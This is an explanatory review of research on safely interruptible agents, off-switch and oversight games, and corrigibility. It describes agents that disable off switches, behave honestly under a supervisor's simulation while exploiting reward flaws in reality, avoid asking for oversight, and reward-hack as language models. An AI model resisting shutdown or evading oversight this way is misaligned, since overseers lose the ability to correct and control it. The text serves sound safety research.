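The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The target is the reward just received, r, plus the discounted value of what comes next in the new state, s′. With γ for the discount, the rules differ only in the action they use to calculate that value:

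| Rule | Target | Next action used |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) | The action the agent actually takes next |
| Safe-Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) | An action drawn from the ordinary policy |

In the two-state world, suppose the agent has just taken *a* in state 1 and an interruption then forces it to take *b* in state 2. Sarsa uses the low value of *b* in state 2 to update its estimate for *a* in state 1, so *a* looks worse each time this happens. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action in state 2, which is still *a*. It records that *b* earned no reward only in its estimate for *b* in state 2.

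Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the best available actions, whatever the agent does. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, under conditions on exploration and the environment, and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its values using a next action drawn from the ordinary policy, even when the agent is about to do something else. This small change makes it safely interruptible in the strong sense too.

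Leike and colleagues tested the prediction in 2017 in their off-switch gridworld, where the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. The on-policy algorithm A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning, did not.

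Rainbow behaved this way only after a small change to its code. When the interruption replaced the agent's choice to go left with a move up, the code had to record the move up. If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that going left gets it stuck, and would again have treated the interruption as part of its environment. Both learners used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, so the experiment illustrates the theorem well but is weak evidence about modern systems.

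### Other changes to an agent's actions

A machine may depart from its policy because a person interrupts it, a safety filter blocks a command, or a motor fails. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers all these cases with one model. It extends the usual description of an environment with a function that gives the probability that the agent actually takes each action, given the state and the policy. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it proceed.

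Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways for an agent to get around such changes. It can steer towards situations where the changes constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its own policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in.

In one experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. In the simulation, the agent receives 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it receives 2 and 3 for the same actions. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives it a reward of −3.

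They compared four learning rules. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa works like ordinary Sarsa. The fourth is an evolution strategy, a black-box method that tries out whole policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward. All 100 training runs of each rule ended in the same policy. The table also gives the average reward that follows from the environment's rules, and the results of two tests based on the 2017 gridworlds:

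| Learning rule | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

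Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned policies that the supervisor caught almost every time. Langlois and Everitt say these are arguably the best of the four agents, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Empirical Sarsa mostly stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earns more than the 1.8 points an agent can earn by being honest in both.

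The results also show that the next action in a rule's update target matters more than whether the rule is on-policy or off-policy. Leike and colleagues had explained the results of their 2017 experiment by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still left the off switch alone.

The whisky test shows that this indifference can also lead agents to ignore harmful changes to their actions. A flask on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. A rule that ignores changes to the agent's actions ignores this one too, so the agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can treat the whisky differently from the off switch. If the training data record the action that the policy chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect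 as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask. This doesn't work when the change depends on the agent's whole policy, as it does with the supervisor who runs simulations.

### Moving the interrupted agent into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison keep interruptions out of the learning process without changing the learning rule. When someone presses the interruption button, the agent's sensor readings come from a simulated copy of its surroundings, and its commands go to a simulated body. The real body halts and waits for remote control. The agent keeps collecting simulated reward, so it has no loss of reward to associate with the button.

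Returning the agent to its real body is harder, because remote control may have left the body far from its work. If the agent resumed control there, it would lose reward on the way back. The method therefore uses a non-learning copy of the agent to control the real body until it reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received. The original keeps learning in the simulation until the copy reaches that state, then takes over the real body.

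With this method, the agent scored 9,967, the same as an agent that nobody interrupts, and it never disabled the button. The score includes reward for imaginary work, since the real body spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back. Without the gradual return, the agent scored 9,758. This version didn't disable the button in the original layout, but it always did after the experimenters moved the button and stopped deducting a point for each step outside the blue cell. The full method still worked after these changes.

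Tasks must be neither easier nor harder in the simulation than in the real environment. If they were easier, the agent could gain by provoking someone to press the button. An agent able to inspect or rewrite the code that switches its sensors could also defeat the method. Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method works. A convincing simulation of a small grid is also far easier to build than one of a busy warehouse.

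### Learning from other agents' interruptions

An agent can learn to prevent interruptions even if nobody ever interrupts it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car loses a little reward for following closely but gains more from the extra speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam then can't slow down when snow on the road makes it necessary.

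The original definition doesn't fit this case well because the best policy for one car depends on what the other has learned. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep trying every action in every state, and that how often people interrupt them doesn't affect what they learn from a given action in a given state.

Q-learning meets this standard when all the agents can see one another's actions. Each agent keeps a value for every combination of actions, so it records the result of a forced action under the combination that occurred. Q-learning doesn't meet the standard when agents see only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match, and interruptions keep forcing the second agent to choose 1. The first agent learns that 0 rarely earns a point, but it can't tell that interruptions are the reason.

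The proposed fix is a signal that tells every agent when any of them has been interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. Discarding single steps is safe here, although deleting whole trials wasn't in the corridor example, because in this model the choice to interrupt depends on the situation before the action and not on its outcome. The remaining steps are therefore still a fair sample of what each action does. But learning now depends on recognising interruptions correctly, and the bias comes back if the signal misses some.

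### What the guarantees require

Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which for a real robot would include driving off the loading dock. The guarantee also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. A warehouse full of glass doesn't meet this condition, because the robot can't undo a breakage.

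Orseau and Armstrong drop the second condition for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They prove that a version of this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, and offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. The proof shows that an agent can learn very well and still be indifferent to interruption. But no computer could run this agent, and the proof gives no reason to expect capable systems to be indifferent unless someone designs them that way.

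The guarantees also hold only in the limit, and they don't bound how long an agent may keep avoiding interruptions. Möhn ran versions of Sarsa and Q-learning on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position was further left for both learners, by 0.06 units for Sarsa and 0.09 for Q-learning. The results were too erratic for Möhn to draw a conclusion. Ending an episode also differs from switching the agent's policy, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that the theorem may not cover an ordinary way of stopping a learner.

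For intervention-dependent rewards, the most important condition is that interruptions must not change the reward itself. El Mhamdi and colleagues state this formally: given the state and action, the reward must be independent of how often people interrupt the agent. Suppose the designers of the two-state world subtract 1 point from the step just before each interruption, as some methods for training robots do. Since interruptions occur half the time in state 2, taking *a* in state 1 now gives an average reward of 0.5. Even if every later step gave its full reward, *a* would be worth only 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so Q-learning too would choose *b*, which is worth 1.8. The max term in Q-learning's target can't correct for this, because the penalty enters through r.

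Even when all the conditions hold, the agent doesn't prepare for interruptions. If staff switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should ideally put down what it is carrying at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong think that planned interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

### Policy gradients and language models

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) explains that GRPO samples several attempts from the same starting point and updates the model according to how each attempt's total reward compares with the group's. GRPO doesn't learn separate values for actions, so it has no equivalent of the max term that protects Q-learning.

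Suppose an agent makes a group of eight attempts at the off-switch gridworld. In four, it presses the button first and scores 38 each time. In the other four, it takes the direct route. It reaches the goal in two of these and scores 42, but in the other two it is interrupted and held until it scores about −100. The group's average is 4.5. Pressing the button scores 33.5 points above that average, while the direct route's mean score is 33.5 points below it, so training makes the agent more likely to press the button.

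Leaving the overridden steps out of the update wouldn't solve this, because each attempt's total would still include the loss. Deleting the interrupted attempts would leave 42 against 38, which correctly favours the direct route. This works only because a coin toss decides which attempts are stopped. If people stop the attempts that are going badly, deleting them produces the same bias as in the corridor example.

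Evidence on policy gradients is limited. A2C, which pressed the button in 2017, is a policy-gradient method, and Leike and colleagues say that such methods aren't safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether a simple modification would always be enough. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment changed the agent's choices so that the actions its policy favoured became the least likely. The evolution strategy adapted to this change and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa ignored it and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE did worst, at −0.54. It neither ignored the change nor adapted well to it, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

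Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with GRPO on four of the 2017 gridworlds. The off-switch world wasn't among them, but a related problem appeared in a world where the agent had to reach a goal on an island without falling into the water. The agent lost a point for every step, and falling in ended the episode. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, since ending the episode quickly lost fewer points than wandering. In one of the runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the model learned to reach the goal. The small penalty for each step was enough to produce this failure, which resembles provoking a stop.

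The study also tested several models in the off-switch world without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. When it got stuck there, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A model can therefore look indifferent to interruption merely because it doesn't understand that it is being interrupted.

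Developers can instead limit what an agent can do about interruptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises them to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. But if interruptions during training still lower the agent's total reward, a policy-gradient method will reinforce other ways of avoiding interruption, such as hiding a problem from the person who decides whether to step in.

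## Treating an intervention as information: off-switch games

A safely interruptible agent learns about its task as though nobody had stopped it. In an off-switch game, the agent instead treats a stop as evidence, which changes its beliefs about what people want but not its reward function. An agent that is trying to give people what they want may then have a positive reason to keep its off switch working.

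### The value of letting a human decide

The model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. It has an action in mind and three possible moves. It can act at once, without giving the human a say. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. The value of deferring is

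Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E is the robot's expected value. The first term is the robot's expected value if the human decides, and the second is the higher of its expected values from acting and from switching off.

Suppose the warehouse robot could take a shortcut through the packing area. It estimates a 60% chance that the supervisor would welcome this, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that the supervisor would hate it, which would be worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the robot defers to a supervisor who always decides correctly, the supervisor stops it in the bad case, for a value of 0, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is therefore worth 3.2 more than acting at once, which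 is the expected harm that the supervisor prevents.

The robot would lose by disabling the switch, even though its task payoff is 10 when it waits and its stop payoff is 0. The task payoff is 10 only because the supervisor stops the robot in the bad cases. With the switch disabled, the robot would take the shortcut in those cases too, and its task payoff would drop to 2.8. If instead lightning disabled the robot 40% of the time, regardless of the shortcut's value, the shortcut would be worth only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, and the robot would gain by protecting itself.

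Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the robot's other moves. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

### How much human error the robot will accept

Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose this one makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the shortcut is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

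0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 only while e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will accept:

| Chance that the shortcut is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect supervisor | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
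| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about the goal gains nothing by asking a human, and if the human might answer wrongly, asking is worse than acting. Acting without asking can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

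They also model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 4, the supervisor allows the good shortcut 92% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.2. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

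C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, so the second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. In the first term, π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The robot therefore benefits from deferring when it is unsure of an action's value and the human's decisions depend on that value in this way.

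People can also look more error-prone than they are. People who compare AI outputs for training usually have to pick a winner, even when they can't rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose this way will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently the next time. They conclude that the robot's model of people should allow for options that a person can't compare.

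In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point the added uncertainty made the robot less useful. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, because it also had to decide which one to propose.

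The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In the shortcut example, deferring to a supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5.08. If the robot could find out for itself whether the shortcut was welcome, it would get 6.

### A confident robot and a mistaken answer

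*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) covers the cases in the lower rows of the table. In one example, a digital assistant called Rob must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to her is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her real preference. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

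Alice's answer can mislead Rob if, for example, Rob mishears it or Alice is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. For any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will stop deferring. Designers could build Rob to assume that people's answers never mislead, but it would then be bad at tasks that require a realistic picture of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

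Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Rob gives up no payoff to hear Alice's answer, and hearing it normally can't make Rob's decision worse. But deferring commits Rob to doing what she says. If 2% of answers are misleading, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob will book regardless of her answer.

Some agents may prefer to refuse information, even when it is free. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real systems will at best approximate it. A system that accounts for this may sometimes do better to refuse information.

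Overruling a mistaken "no" isn't always bad, as the toddler example shows, and Neth accepts that Rob acts sensibly if its initial beliefs are sensible. But people would build a robot like Rob because they can't write down their preferences correctly, and writing down the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably as hard. Rob estimates that little is at stake in deciding whether to ask, but that estimate depends on the same beliefs. A robot with the wrong beliefs could be just as confident about something irreversible. Neth borrows an example in which a robot carries out a plan to stop climate change that also turns the sky permanently orange.

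### Mistakes that the robot doesn't know about

The argument can fail even if the human makes no errors. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers programming errors in a robot of this type. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's reward function from the human's behaviour.

In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and the true value is −50, it takes the risky action. These cases lower the average by 2.5, and the others can't raise it by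 more than 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

Adding an off switch worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty AI believes it has something better to do. Carey tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** If the AI has to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can take a route on which nobody is able to shut it down, a faulty one takes it.
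- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty AI now obeys, but a working one also prefers shutdown to its task, so the human gets nothing from either.
- **A compensatory reward.** The faulty AI stays within reach of the button if the detour loses it a little reward, and avoids the button if the detour gains it a little. It might gain, for example, by using the button's parts for something else.

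Another safeguard lets the AI act independently only after its model has correctly predicted the human's orders for a while. Carey points out that this fails if the model can't tell two actions apart. An AI that confuses shutting down with carrying on will seem to predict every order perfectly.

Carey chose the numbers so that the rare fault would outweigh everything else, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Asking helps a robot only when it is uncertain about the answer. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, which the robot may not have allowed for. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and whose code people can verify. The AI should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it.

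### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information and finds that even a correctly designed AI working for a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding oversight.

In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

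| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. This gives an overall average of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant then sometimes runs code that the user would have refused, but it avoids the crash worth −5 and successfully deletes the files in the other two cases.

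Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything the AI knows, and never needs to defer if the AI knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full version number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less.

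Communication solves the problem if the AI can describe everything it has observed, including which type of code it has, because it can then always leave the decision to the human. Limited communication may not solve it. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one extra possible message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Better information and communication never lower the payoff of the best joint plan, but that plan may involve less oversight.

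The effects of information on deference also occur when the user infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving such a user more information can even lower the payoff, so the assistant has a reason to keep her less informed.

In these games the AI avoids oversight because doing so gives the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the extra 0.75 points might not be worth the loss of control. They don't know how often such situations arise in practice, but the examples show that how often an AI asks for permission is a poor measure of how well its goals match its user's.

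### What happens when oversight has a price

The off-switch game includes no penalty for using the human's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds one. At each step, an AI with a fixed policy proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

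The main theorem assumes that each player's expected total reward is the sum of a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices can't affect, and that the human's private part doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. Under these assumptions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. The AI can't affect its own private part, so its gain must come from the shared part, which the human receives too.

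The easiest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem true by definition. Overman and Bayati's reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and smaller ones each time the AI asks or the human oversees. If each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit allows quite a lot of harm, since it is 40 when γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1.

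The first test of the idea used a grid where the AI had learned efficient routes before the experimenters put lava on them. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The overseer didn't know the way to the goal and could only replace the AI's move with a random safe one. After training, the AI and the overseer avoided the lava completely and used oversight on about 28% of steps.

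The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. On scenarios held out from training, the AI asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This is a good result for learning when to ask, but the experimenters had decided in advance which steps were risky, and no real person oversaw the AI.

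The penalty for asking keeps the AI from asking about everything, but it also rewards the AI for avoiding oversight. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point for asking about the shortcut. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the shortcut is good, asking a perfect supervisor is worth 5 points after the penalty, more than the 2.8 for acting at once. If it is 90% sure, asking is worth 8 and acting is worth 8.2, so it doesn't ask. With the penalties in the lava experiment, checking a single decision is worthwhile only if the risk of a violation is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

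That may be a sensible threshold if the penalties are right. But any harm missing from the designers' list of unsafe actions has a penalty of zero, so asking about it always loses reward. This gives the AI an incentive to avoid oversight of such harms.

The penalties for asking and overseeing can also leave the players stuck with an AI that never asks and a human who never oversees. Either one would lose reward by changing alone, however dangerous the AI's actions are. Overman and Bayati prove that there is a safe policy with as little oversight as possible, and that neither player can improve on it by switching to another safe policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy, although it did in their experiments.

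*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a similar failure in a warehouse. A robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, which is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is giving way. The robot's sensors have found a damaged bracket, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking and brings down the stack.

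The failure disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then stops it whenever it asks. The robot still doesn't know whether she is the kind of operator who would object to the damage, and asking is worthwhile if the probability that she is exceeds

price of asking / (840 − price of overseeing).

Overseeing carries no penalty in this example, so the threshold for asking is 100/840, or about 12%. The robot estimates the probability at 50%, so it should ask. If asking carried a penalty of 500, the threshold would be about 60%, and the best joint plan would be for the robot to go ahead with the grab, knowing about the bracket.

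Over many rounds, the operator can learn from fallen stacks that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also deliberately make a request she will ignore, so that she takes the next one seriously. This is worthwhile only if the robot gives enough weight to later rounds. Removing any penalty for oversight wouldn't necessarily be better, since a robot that asks about everything teaches its operator to ignore it.

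### Putting deference ahead of the task

All these robots weigh deference against something else, and with the wrong beliefs or payoffs they don't defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to prevent this by dividing the agent's utility into five parts, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. The deference part is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the parts, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

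Finite weights can do this only if the task's value has a limit. If deference has a weight of 50, acting without asking loses 100 points, so the robot will do it whenever it expects to gain more than 100 from the task. The paper's proof avoids this by capping task utility at a known value and setting the weights accordingly. If the cap is wrong, the guarantee fails, just as a 4-point aversion to disobedience fails when the stakes rise.

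Benavoli and colleagues remove the need for a cap by giving their agent utilities that lack the Archimedean property. Ordinary numbers have this property, which means that enough small gains eventually exceed any fixed amount. Their agent instead compares options first by whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. They note that a robot can't easily learn from preference data how the value of shutting down depends on what the human has asked for.

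Absolute priority makes deference independent of the robot's confidence, the supervisor's error rate and what each of them knows, so it deals with the objections from Neth and from Garber and colleagues. But it also makes the robot defer when it shouldn't. With a supervisor who decides by tossing a coin, asking about the shortcut is worth 6 − 9.2 × 0.5 = 1.4, half as much as acting at once. The file-deleting assistant would always ask and get 1 instead of 1.75, and the car would do what the toddler told it. *Core Safety Values* also proves that an agent can satisfy the requirements for corrigibility and still do people more harm than good. The paper's guarantee that the agent benefits people requires a supervisor who reliably stops the agent when stopping is better.

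An agent that needs approval for every action also takes up a lot of human time. The version from Benavoli and colleagues takes up less, because the priority applies to shutdown instructions and the robot can work freely until it receives one. But as with Thorstad's proposal, the robot may still gain by keeping people from giving that instruction.

Repeated decisions cause a subtler problem. Suppose the robot gets 1 deference point whenever it waits for approval and loses 1 whenever it doesn't. If disobeying once would keep it switched on for ten more decisions, it would give up 2 points now and could earn 10 later. Ranking deference above the task doesn't help, because deference now conflicts with deference later. *Core Safety Values* rules this out by requiring the gaps between the weighted parts to be larger than any possible sum of future rewards. Those conditions can hold only if the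 discount factor is below 1/11. The agent would then value a reward one step away at less than an eleventh of what it would be worth now, and would have trouble planning a task such as a delivery.

Ranking also only partly answers Carey's objection, since a sign error in the deference part would make the robot avoid oversight above all else. If developers train the parts instead of writing them by hand, the paper's upper limit on the probability of failure in a single decision rises in proportion to the training errors. But designers would have much less to get right. They would need a reliable measure of whether the robot has deferred and whether its switch still works, which is closer to Carey's small, verifiable module than to a complete account of what people want.

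## Robots penalised for human takeovers

The robots in off-switch games treat a stop as evidence about what people want. Many real robots learn from interventions in a cruder way, through training software that subtracts reward when a person takes control. Unlike the designers of safely interruptible agents, the engineers who build them want each takeover to change what the robot learns, so that people intervene less often.

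### A penalty for the step before a takeover

In the basic recipe, the step that leads to a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. In the notation used earlier, T is 0 and S is −1, so an action's value is −p(a). The robot can raise its score only by making takeovers rarer or later. Delaying a takeover helps because future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

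*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested an early version in Atari games. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training. When the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, the human substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over the supervision.

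Blocking dangerous actions and penalising the agent for them prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and cut deaths in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that were penalised but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they kept forgetting how bad the catastrophes were and had to cause more to relearn it. In Road Runner, the agent also found, by trial and error alone, situations in which the network imitating the supervisor failed to recognise a dangerous action.

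The Atari agents also earned the game's ordinary reward. *RLIF* derives its reward from takeovers alone, on the reasoning that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who brakes just before a collision hasn't shown the car how to drive, but the timing shows that something had already gone wrong. The method therefore assumes that people tend to intervene when the robot is doing badly, but not that their corrections are good.

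One test used a simulated walking robot and a simulated expert that could score only about 20 on a scale where a good walker scores 100. The robot learned to score 103 when the expert stepped in because its own action would have been clearly better, but scored 19 when the expert stepped in at random. A method that copied the expert's corrections scored 12. Timing mattered less for a hopping robot, which averaged 109 with well-timed interventions and 91 with random ones, so it must have learned a good deal from something other than the timing. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg every time, and it also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

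### Many ways to avoid a takeover

Suppose the warehouse supervisor takes over only when the robot drives fast past the glass. Driving fast everywhere brings 10 deliveries and 3 takeovers an hour. Slowing down near the glass brings 7 deliveries and no takeovers. Staying parked brings neither. Under the basic recipe, the first policy scores −3 an hour and the other two score 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish careful driving from parking.

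Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give a general account of this problem. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(state s and action a at step t).

The sum runs over all steps t, and γ is the discount factor. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action a in state s, the policy's intervention rate is

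I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. If policies can include random choices, the possible values of d form a polytope, which is a polygon generalised to any number of dimensions. The intervention rate is linear in d, so it is lowest at a corner, along an edge or across some larger face of this shape. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of lowest points the minimal-intervention face. In the warehouse, it is an edge with careful driving at one end and parking at the other, and every mixture of the two lies on it.

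The size of the face depends on the supervisor. It is a single point if the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, but contains many policies if the supervisor objects to only one action in one state. In the warehouse, the true task reward of two policies on the face can differ by as much as 7 deliveries an hour. When the largest such difference is small, any policy that avoids takeovers is nearly as good as the best of them. When it is large, the robot needs some other way to choose among them, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that no single way is right for every task.

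RLIF does choose, though not by anything related to the task. Its learning algorithm favours variety in the robot's actions, so among policies that avoid takeovers it leans towards the more random ones. Pronovost and colleagues instead favour policies close to a prior policy, such as one the robot has learned from demonstrations. Their method is called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT, and it scores each step as

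−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀).

The KL term measures how far the robot's action probabilities π depart from those of the prior policy π₀, and ω is a small weight. The paper proves that anchoring the robot to its prior in this way can't raise the intervention rate above the prior's, and lowers it unless it is already as low as possible.

### The lander that stayed off the ground

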